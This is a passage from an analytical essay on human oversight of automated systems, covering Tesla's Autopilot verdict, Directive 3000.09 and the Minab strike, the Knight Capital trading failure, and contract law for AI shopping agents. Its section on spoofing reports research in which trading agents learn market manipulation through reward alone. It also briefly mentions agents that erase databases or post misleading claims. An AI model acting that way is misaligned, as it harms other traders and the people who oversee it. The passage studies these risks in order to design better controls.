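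In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes the two main design complaints: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and did too little to check that they were paying attention. The plaintiffs also argued that the name "Autopilot" misled people. Tesla replied that no such system could have prevented the crash, and the jury evidently gave considerable weight to McGee's distraction. Tesla still had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled separately.

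The verdict divides the blame but does little to help supervisors. Marquette University Law School notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes are the drivers. In most states, a driver found 67% at fault would recover nothing from Tesla. Benavides's family and Angulo could recover because they were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise the car. Criminal charges also still fall mainly on drivers. In 2022 California prosecutors charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter after an Autopilot crash that killed two people, in what Newsday described as probably the first felony case of its kind.

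In February 2026, trial judge Beth Bloom refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The dispute then moved to a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to set the verdict aside, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that Florida law imposes the three-to-one limit. The limit would cut the punitive award to about $129 million but would not change the finding that Tesla was partly responsible.

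### Cars with no supervising driver

Elish reports that Google, by contrast, changed the direction of its self-driving project after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the handover from software to driver. If nobody sits at the wheel, there is no driver to blame, so legal responsibility has to fall on someone else.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how a car drives before the car can legally count as self-driving. A person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. If the car asks that person to take over, the protection lasts until a set handover period has passed, so an alert 0.2 seconds before impact would not make the person responsible. If a car has no such person, a licensed operator takes on the duties. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in 2027. In California, a 2024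 law, AB 1777, lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

The British protection would not have covered Vasquez or McGee, however, because a car that needs constant watching is not self-driving under the Act, and its driver remains responsible. The law therefore protects people who are allowed to stop paying attention but leaves the full legal risk with those who have to watch a nearly reliable system all day.

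Driverless taxi services still employ people to help the cars. When a taxi run by Waymo, the successor to Google's project, meets something confusing, such as a blocked street, it can send a question to remote staff. They can explain the scene or suggest a path, but the software keeps control of the steering and brakes. Kusano and colleagues (2025), mostly Waymo researchers, compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The comparison was with ordinary drivers, so it doesn't show whether an attentive supervisor would have prevented some of the remaining crashes.

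Remote help is more like an approval point than like Vasquez's job. The car's software determines when to send a request, and the person answers a specific question instead of watching for hours for something to go wrong. This works at a blocked street because the car can stop until the answer comes, but the software has to brake for a pedestrian 20 metres ahead without requesting help.

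## Human judgment over the use of force

A driverless taxi has to brake for a pedestrian without asking anyone, but a commander planning a missile strike on a building often has days to decide, which leaves time for human approval. Human approval is also more necessary for a strike, because nobody can reverse a death and the people in the building never accepted the risk. The United States has had a policy on human judgment in the use of weapons since 2012, but it does not require a person to approve each strike.

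### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an *autonomous weapon* as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. The weapon is still autonomous if a human on the loop watches it and can stop it. A *semi-autonomous weapon* engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not any tank of a given model.

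An autonomous weapon normally needs two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before the armed forces field it. Three top officials must agree each time. Among other things, they check that lawyers have examined the weapon and that it will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, break off or ask the operator. These reviews authorise a type of weapon in advance, but they don't settle how much a person has to decide in any particular attack.

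Some autonomous weapons need no senior review, including supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or a base by shooting at incoming objects. They are exempt because an attack can leave too little time for a person to approve each shot. If 30 missiles reach a ship within two minutes, for example, the crew has an average of four seconds to approve each interception. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

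The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a commentary from July 2026, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. In the commentary's example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. A commander selected the formation, but it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks, or whether that commander is responsible if they hit something unlawfully.

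"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is a legal standard, like "effective oversight". Judge Hand could say what reasonable care meant in New York Harbor because barge owners sued each other in open court. No comparable public cases define the standard in Directive 3000.09. The Defense Department both wrote the directive and applies it, and a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to make the reviews transparent, and noted that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has been active in the use of armed drones. A legislative provision listed by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, calls for notice to Congress within 30 days of any waiver, with reasons. Congress would then learn when the department skipped a review, but not how it interpreted "appropriate"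 in the reviews it held.

### The revision due in September 2026

The department did not revise the directive in 2025. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave it 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered yearly reviews. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but also for systems that respect the chain of command. In a letter a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops.

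In the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI mandate* still urged the Pentagon to use the update to build human control into the weapons. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since. In June, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported on a Senate defence bill that would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law for attacks planned with AI. The Pentagon could then no longer drop the phrase on its own, but it would still have to work out what it meant.

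### Approving every strike

A stricter rule would require a human in the loop for every strike. People often mistakenly assume that the United States already has this rule. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank commentary on the directive's 2012 version, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy.

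An approval rule would be easy to audit, since a log would have to record who approved each strike and when. But without an exception, the rule would stop a ship from defending itself against an attack by 30 missiles. It would also allow a strike on a school if an officer had approved it based on an old photograph.

The draft texts in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons don't require approval of each strike either. A group of government experts has discussed the subject since 2016, and its 2025 drafts refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The American wording doesn't include "control", and the difference matters because a commander who thinks hard and then releases a weapon that nobody can recall has exercised judgment but has little control afterwards. The drafts also mention limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, which a commander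 can set in advance.

A treaty along these lines would bind governments, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states and organisations want regulation or a ban. The UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. In July 2026, Just Security judged that the talks had made modest progress but not met their main goals, partly because governments disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

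### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The American forces were using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff find targets. Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026).

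President Trump at first blamed Iran for the deaths. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members who had taken part, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded on 13 July that the Pentagon release its findings, Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

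Most of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters. Erfan's openly partisan newsletter retells a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the Pentagon's review. Those officials named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing causes, but the newsletter's headline blames AI alone. Newsweek adds that the military ignored warnings. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

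Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a human makes the final decision. Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, told a conference in October that he believed a human had made the final call. His belief is weaker evidence than a log entry would be, and neither he nor Amodei described what the human had seen.

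These accounts are compatible. If an old record listed the building as a military site, Maven could have worked as designed when it recommended the site, an officer could have approved the strike, and the staff could still have trusted the recommendation too much.

Directive 3000.09 would have done little to prevent this. A Tomahawk fired at a building that people have already chosen is at most semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, and it is doubtful whether targeting software counts as a weapon under it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that it should, and that the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, should be treated as a weapon system. Under that definition, reviewers might have asked before the war how Maven dealt with records that were years old.

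### One target every 86 seconds

Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means one strike every 86 seconds on average. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The 86-second average alone doesn't confirm this, because it measures how often strikes happened, not how long anyone spent on each one.

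If 50 teams worked in parallel, each could have spent 72 minutes per target and still kept up. Two hours of work per target would come to 2,000 hours, or about 83 people on duty around the clock, which is feasible for a large military headquarters. Staff may also have reviewed many of the targets, particularly buildings, long before the war began. The time per target is also only an average. An isolated radar station might need five minutes, while a building in the middle of a town might need a whole day.

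The number of reviewers, the minutes they spent on each file and the share of proposals they refused would be much more informative. So would a test like the one that would suit Marta's benefits office, with known errors hidden among the real files. If the reviewers refused none of 1,000 proposals, either the list was extremely good or their approval was nominal, and only such a test could show which.

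### Who must answer for a killing

One argument for human approval rests on accountability and applies however accurate the software is. Killing someone without adequate justification is a grave wrong, so whoever kills owes an explanation to the victim's family and to the society in whose name they acted. Software cannot owe an explanation, feel guilt or go to prison, so the argument concludes that a person must make the decision. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a version of this argument in 2007, writing that it is unethical to fight with a weapon if nobody can justly be blamed for the deaths it causes. This differs from the view that human review respects the dignity of a person refused a loan or a job, because a person who has been killed cannot take part in a hearing.

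*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes what it is like to answer for such a decision. In August 2009, Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, the snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, but the location was wrong. The fire hit two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told the commander about having made the decision and took responsibility for it.

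Ramos opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat but accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. The story is weak evidence that people judge better than machines. Ramos's judgment failed even though every source agreed, and Ramos thinks software that could flag contradictions might have changed the outcome. But it was clear to the commander who had made the decision.

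The argument shows that somebody must be answerable, but not necessarily that somebody must approve each strike. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon over an area can answer for releasing it. A defender of approval would reply that this commander can explain why the weapon was there but not why it struck a particular house, which the family in that house will want to know. This reply is fair, and it applies most strongly to weapons that search for people over a wide area.

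The opposite argument is that someone who approves targets at high volume is answerable for them but exercises very little judgment. Suppose a captain approves 120 targets in a 12-hour shift, or one every six minutes. For one target, her screen shows coordinates, the label "naval compound" and a photograph several years old. One of the buildings is now a school. When investigators ask why she approved the target, she can say only that the system listed it as a compound. She is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, while the people who cut the analysts' jobs or set the pace could explain far more. The directive's ethical principles make personnel responsible for developing and deploying AI as well as for using it, so an inquiry has grounds to question those people too.

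The captain would be hard to hold criminally liable for the same reason as Grigorev, who knew which command would run but not what it would delete. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, although some international tribunals have accepted recklessness. An officer who honestly believed that the school was a naval compound did not intend to attack children. EconoTimes reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths at Minab and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A prosecutor would still need to find out what the people who approved the strike knew.

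Answerability also requires that somebody give an answer. If Petraeus is right, a person approved the Minab strike, but nine months later the Pentagon had not published an account from which the families could learn why it happened.

### Precautions before the last click

The law of war already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Much of that work happens well before final approval. If the press accounts are right, the error at Minab was in the data, and a careful officer looking at the same data would probably have made the same mistake.

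The officer needs a newer photograph. Adding a second officer would not help much, because two officers who look at the same outdated photograph do not judge independently.

Suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes to get a recent image of a building and confirm its current use. Checking 1,000 buildings would take 500 hours, or about 63 analysts working one eight-hour day. Since buildings don't move, they can do much of this work before a war starts. Under Hand's formula, the burden is tiny compared with the loss of a school full of children, even if only one record in 1,000 is wrong.

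A commander could turn this into a rule. For example, the software could be barred from proposing a building as a target unless an analyst has confirmed within the past 30 days what the building is used for. An auditor could check compliance, and the approving officer would have better information. The rule would also need to halt a strike when somebody raises a warning until a named person has resolved it, because the military reportedly ignored warnings about Minab.

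These precautions have limits. A truck carrying a missile launcher may move within the hour, so the last person to see a live picture may be the only one who can notice children beside it. Verification can also become a formality, just as approval can. If an office has lost most of its staff, the remaining analysts will be tempted to click "confirmed" on old records. Still, they have more time than the captain and can look for evidence that her screen doesn't show.

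### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Private contracts can also limit autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued three memoranda. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes them as an "AI-first" programme at wartime speed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that suppliers would have to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March the department took what the association calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

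The White House memorandum of June then made the government's position a general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, with exceptions lasting up to a year.

Anthropic's terms were stricter than Directive 3000.09, which permits an autonomous weapon once it has passed the required reviews. A clause allowing "any lawful use" removes that difference, because the directive does not make such weapons unlawful. The government has a serious reason for wanting the clause. A supplier that could switch off a targeting system during a battle would have power over national defence without a mandate from voters.

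A contract term is also a weak legal standard because it binds only the two parties. The family of someone killed in breach of it would usually have no claim, and the customer can switch to a supplier with looser terms. A statute would avoid both weaknesses if it applied to every supplier and let somebody outside the contract enforce it. Still, a supplier may know better than its customer how often a model makes mistakes, so a government that forbids suppliers from setting any restrictions may lose a warning that the model isn't reliable enough to choose targets.

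Anthropic's restriction would probably not have prevented the strike on Minab, even if Claude played a part in it. The restriction concerned fully autonomous weapons, and if Petraeus is right, a person made the final decision. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not require that person to have a recent photograph.

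## Automated trading, where no one can approve each action

Trading software can send more than a thousand orders in a second, far faster than a captain who approves a strike every six minutes. A single order for 100 shares does almost no harm, but on 1 August 2012, millions of orders sent over about 45 minutes cost Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, more than $460 million. Nobody can approve each order at that speed, so financial law relies mainly on limits that stop the software automatically. The law requires a person's approval only where the software can wait for it.

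### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated the failure. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the failure began with an update to SMARS, the program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

The New York Stock Exchange was about to launch a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new code to take part. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It reused the setting on each order that had turned Power Peg on. This setting started the new function on servers that had the new code, but still started Power Peg on any server that did not.

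Staff began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. No one else checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the code and did not retest Power Peg. So when orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg kept trading for customers whose orders it had already filled.

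Knight had a chance to notice the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading. Some other investors got better or worse prices that morning than they otherwise would have.

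### Approving orders and watching positions

If a person needed 20 seconds to approve an order, approving 4 million orders would take about 22,000 hours. Knight would have needed almost 30,000 reviewers to keep up during those 45 minutes. They would probably have caught very little, because the average trade was for about 100 shares and looked like any other.

Approving each of the 212 customer orders would have taken one person at Knight a little over an hour, but it would not have caught the error, because the orders were genuine. The error arose afterwards, when the software filled them again and again, and it was visible only in the total. One part of Knight's system recorded that the orders had been filled but did not pass this on to SMARS.

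Unlike Vasquez, who was looking away from the road, Knight's senior staff saw at the opening that large positions were building up in an internal account. Their monitoring program sent no alerts, did not display the account's limit, and lagged when trading was heavy, so its figures were wrong. The account collected positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where these came from. Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg as well.

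The account had a limit of $2 million. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a program that enforced the limit would have stopped the trading almost at once. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order, so the person watching had to remember it.

### Limits that block an order

The SEC treated that missing connection as a breach of its Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange to have "reasonably designed" controls. These must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have the wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight paid $12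 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

"Reasonably designed" is an objective standard, so the SEC could judge Knight's controls without asking about anyone's purpose. The SEC called the violations wilful, but here the word means only that someone knew what they were doing, even if they did not know it broke a rule.

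The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) sets out the EU's equivalent, a technical standard known as RTS 6. It came four years after the Knight incident and applies to European firms, but it addresses most of what went wrong there.

| What RTS 6 requires | What happened at Knight |
|---|---|
| A designated person reviews each material change beforehand | Nobody checked the eight servers |
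| Limits on order price, value, volume and number of messages block orders automatically | The $2 million limit blocked nothing |
| Software that repeats a strategy too often switches off until a designated employee restarts it | SMARS kept repeating orders it had already filled |
| Monitoring systems raise an alert within five seconds | The monitoring program sent no alerts |
| A "kill" function can cancel all unexecuted orders immediately | Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS |

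A kill function cancels only unfilled orders, so it could not have undone Knight's 4 million trades. Someone also has to decide to use it, perhaps before anyone knows the cause of the problem, whereas an automatic limit works without that decision.

RTS 6 lets each firm set its own limits, since a limit that suits a small fund would be far too low for a large bank. A firm could also set a limit so high that it never blocks anything. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, reviewed firms' limits with national authorities in 2024 and found that practices often differed and were not always robust. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not binding, therefore advises that traders should be unable to override a "hard" block or get around it by splitting an order. A limit on the combined total would also catch the two $450 payments that escape a $500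 approval rule.

ESMA also expects firms to compare the running total of the small orders with the original order. Knight already limited the prices of its orders to within 9.5% of the market. That limit did not apply to these 212 orders, and a price limit can't catch repeated orders that are fairly priced.

A legal duty to have limits does not ensure that the limits work. The American rule had applied to Knight for about a year, and the firm's compliance department had concluded that it met the rule. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices from leftover test data. Knight fixed that system without considering whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The risk of losing its own money had not made Knight careful enough either.

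### Where a person still decides

RTS 6 still requires human approval for a few decisions. A person named by senior management must authorise each new trading algorithm or substantial update before the firm uses it. Software that has switched itself off after too many repetitions must stay off until a designated employee restarts it. A firm may submit an order that its limits have blocked only in exceptional circumstances and for that trade alone, after risk managers have checked it and a designated person has authorised it. ESMA adds that risk managers and compliance staff should take part in any change to a hard limit.

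In each case the software is waiting, so the person has time to investigate. Suppose a second technician, paid $90 an hour, had spent half an hour comparing Knight's eight servers. Under Hand's formula, that comparison is worth its $45 cost if it prevents one $460 million loss in ten million installations. The technician would also have had a specific question to answer, which was whether all eight servers held the same code.

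Approval easily becomes a formality when the approver has no such question to answer. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certificate, which stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule when it should have stated that the controls complied. The chief executive did not notice the error, and eight senior employees had signed a report containing a similar error.

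These rules still apply when a firm adds an approver. ESMA notes that some firms have a trader authorise orders before they go out, but it still counts this as algorithmic trading because an algorithm has determined part of the order, such as its price or timing. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, does not apply once a person takes a real part in the decision.

### Spoofing that nobody intended

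Knight's orders were accidental, and the SEC could deal with them through a rule about controls. Market manipulation is harder to deal with because several offences depend on the trader's purpose. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) defines *spoofing* as placing bids or offers "with the intent to cancel before execution". The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned spoofing in the United States.

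Suppose a trading agent has 1,000 shares to sell, and the highest bid is $20.00. It places orders to buy 50,000 shares at $19.99. Other traders mistake these orders for real demand and raise their bids to $20.04. The agent sells at $20.04, gaining an extra $40, and cancels its large orders. Honest traders also cancel orders when prices move, so what distinguishes them from this agent is their intent when placing the orders.

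*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) imagines a responsible developer who trains an agent by *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. The developer hopes only for a profitable strategy. The paper argues that a human trader can hardly spoof by accident, but it demonstrates that an agent without constraints can learn to spoof because spoofing is profitable. It also proposes a way to train the agent to avoid spoofing. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) cites studies suggesting that agents can discover manipulation through reward alone. If an agent learns to spoof this way, there may be nobody at the firm who intended to cancel its orders.

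Approving each order would not fill this gap even if there were time. The approver would see an order to buy 50,000 shares and later a cancellation, either of which could be lawful. Approval before deployment is more likely to fill it, because test results can show the pattern. If they show that the agent nearly always cancels its large buy orders just after selling, whoever authorises it anyway knows what it does, and a prosecutor could argue that this person intended the result. But if the firm never tests for spoofing, the person who authorises the agent won't have this knowledge.

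RTS 6 reduces that incentive by requiring firms to run automated surveillance of all their trading for signs of manipulation, and compliance staff to assess suspicious activity and act on it. The Market Access Rule similarly requires controls reasonably designed to ensure compliance with all regulatory requirements. A regulator could therefore penalise a broker for failing to detect its agent's spoofing without proving that anyone meant to spoof. Ayres and Balkin's standard of reasonable care would lead to much the same result.

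Lawmakers can also define the offence by its effect. Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A court could instead infer intent from the agent's conduct, as Gervais and Nay suggest. Repeated cancellations just after a sale would be good evidence.

Hall, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, asks what could replace *scienter*, the guilty state of mind in securities law, if no person is behind a financial crime. A duty to have reasonable controls is only a partial replacement. An agent may discover a form of manipulation that no surveillance program detects. If the firm's controls were reasonable, the firm has met its duty, and the traders on the other side bear the loss. An offence defined by the effect of the agent's trading would cover that case, but it would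 also punish firms that did all they reasonably could.

### Regulators and trading agents in 2026

RTS 6 does not mention AI, but ESMA's February briefing explains how the standard applies to AI. Firms should consider retesting an algorithm after retraining its model, and should watch for small adjustments that add up to a large untested change. They must also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, which may be difficult if the orders depend on a large language model. ESMA notes that algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use under the AI Act. A trading agent is therefore subject to the limits in RTS 6 but not to Article 14's oversight duty.

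American regulators are at an earlier stage. On 28 October the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the derivatives regulator, held a forum on whether and how its rules apply when autonomous agents trade for people. The agenda proposed no new rule, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026), Chairman Michael Selig asked who is accountable for such software and gave the example of a refrigerator that stakes Ether, a cryptocurrency. Democrats on a House committee have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) similar questions about agents on retail brokerage platforms, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

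*SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator plans guidance that would preserve human accountability and oversight "throughout the workflow". Fast trading would have to stop if this required a person to approve each order, but firms could comply if a person had to approve only the agent and its limits.

Some in the industry would rather rely on *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that code does what its specification requires. John Lothian News reports that participants in a CFTC advisory meeting proposed it for agents. It might have exposed the missing share count in Power Peg, but not the server the technician forgot. Using it to rule out spoofing would require a precise specification of spoofing, and the usual definition depends on intent.

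*Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that human traders base this view on the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. Their view may be biased because they have jobs to protect. ESMA observes that some firms already use advanced AI to generate signals that conventional software turns into orders, "often directly with no human intervention".

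### Actions without a price

Automatic limits suit trading because every order has a size and a price that can be compared with the current market price. A shopping agent's purchases also have prices, but actions such as running `terraform destroy` or publishing a blog post that accuses a roofer of fraud do not.

Some RTS 6 controls limit the number of actions rather than the amount of money, and these would work for almost any agent. Suppose Ilse's recruitment agent had to stop after 50 rejections in an hour until she restarted it. When the website began losing certificates, the agent would have rejected 50 people instead of 90, and the pause would have given her a reason to look. But such a limit only helps when harm builds up through repetition, as it did at Knight. It would not have helped at PocketOS, where a single call could erase a database and its backups.

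Outside trading, a company can sometimes set a numeric limit of its own. A hosting firm could count the records that a command would delete and block any command that deletes more than 1,000. This limit would have protected Grigorev's course platform. But a record count measures harm less reliably than money does in a trading firm, because losing 200 encryption keys may do more harm than losing a million lines of old logs. For many actions, it is safer to block the whole category and have a person lift the block when necessary, as with the deletion protection that Grigorev switched on after his loss.

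The testing requirement is harder to apply to AI agents. RTS 6 requires a trading firm to test its systems each year at twice the highest volume of the previous six months. An agent that does unrelated tasks, such as booking flights and cleaning up servers, has no comparable maximum to test against.

Trading agents may also start to do things other than trade. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* used a market simulation to study an agent that could both trade and write social media posts with a language model. The concern is a "pump and dump", in which someone makes false or exaggerated claims about shares they own to raise the price before selling. A limit on price and size would cover the agent's orders but not its posts. The firm would have to read each post before it went out, as Dana should have done, or not let the agent post.

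## Purchases and contracts made by agents

A price limit can keep a shopping agent from overpaying, but not from buying the wrong thing. Each purchase is a contract that can bind the user to pay for something they never looked at. This was true under American law long before AI shopping agents existed, but it is much less clear who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

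The District of Columbia and every US state except New York have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts for someone without that person reviewing each step. The wording in force in Massachusetts, published as the state Legislature's *Section 14*, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. It also lets an electronic agent form a contract with a person.

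A contract normally requires an intention to make it. According to the Act's official comments, that intention comes from programming and using the machine. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to the person whose act it was, and the comments treat the act of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. In one example, a company's computer sends a purchase order when it receives certain stock figures, and the order is attributed to the company.

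The drafters assumed that such programs would do only what their programming allowed, but they also foresaw programs that might learn and act autonomously, and they expected courts to adapt the definition. A court could decide that today's agents are too unpredictable to count as their users' tools, but then no purchase by an agent would reliably bind anyone, and sellers would have good reason to refuse to deal with agents.

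Ayres and Balkin would have courts ascribe intentions to programs where necessary, and the Act already does something similar for contracts. The user therefore doesn't need to click "approve" to supply the intention to buy. Approval matters more when there is a mistake, because section 14 leaves the effect of mistakes to other rules.

### Section 10 and the confirmation page

Suppose a buyer types 1,000 into a seller's order form but wants only 100. A sales clerk might phone to check, but software will probably ship the goods. Section 10 lets an individual undo an error like this if the seller's electronic agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The buyer must tell the seller promptly after discovering the error, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used them. The seller's terms cannot remove this right.

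A seller can avoid the risk by showing a page that lists the order for the buyer to confirm, though the Act does not require one. A seller of $3 phone cases might skip the page and accept a few cancellations, while a seller of $30,000 machines would be unwise to do so. Because the party that designs the checkout bears the cost of uncorrected errors, legislators did not have to decide which purchases need a confirmation. The confirmation page works like a very narrow safe harbour, since a buyer who confirmed the order loses the special right to cancel but can still rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

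The rule covers mistakes that an individual makes while dealing with *another* person's electronic agent, so it does little for someone whose own agent makes the error. If the seller shows a confirmation page to a shopping agent, the agent will confirm the order it has just placed without any person seeing the page.

That leaves the law of mistake, which usually helps a mistaken buyer only if the seller knew or should have known of the mistake. The court in *Quoine v B2C2* looked at what the programmer knew, but the trades in that case were at about 250 times the market rate, according to Solicitors Journal. The programmers of an airline's booking system can't know which day a particular traveller wants to fly, and a ticket for the wrong day looks like any other sale. The same 2026 article reported no known court case directly on point for AI agents.

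### Was the payment authorised?

Whether the customer authorised the payment is a separate question under payment law. If they did not, American customers who notify their bank in time typically lose at most $50 on a credit card and at most $500 on a debit card or other electronic transfer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025).

US rules on unauthorised payments suit theft better than unintended purchases by an agent. The *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, treat a transfer as unauthorised if someone made it with login details stolen in a data breach. But a user who connects a bank account to a shopping agent has handed over the details willingly. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), Regulation E, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, then presumes that the user authorised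 the payment, even if the agent did something the user never intended.

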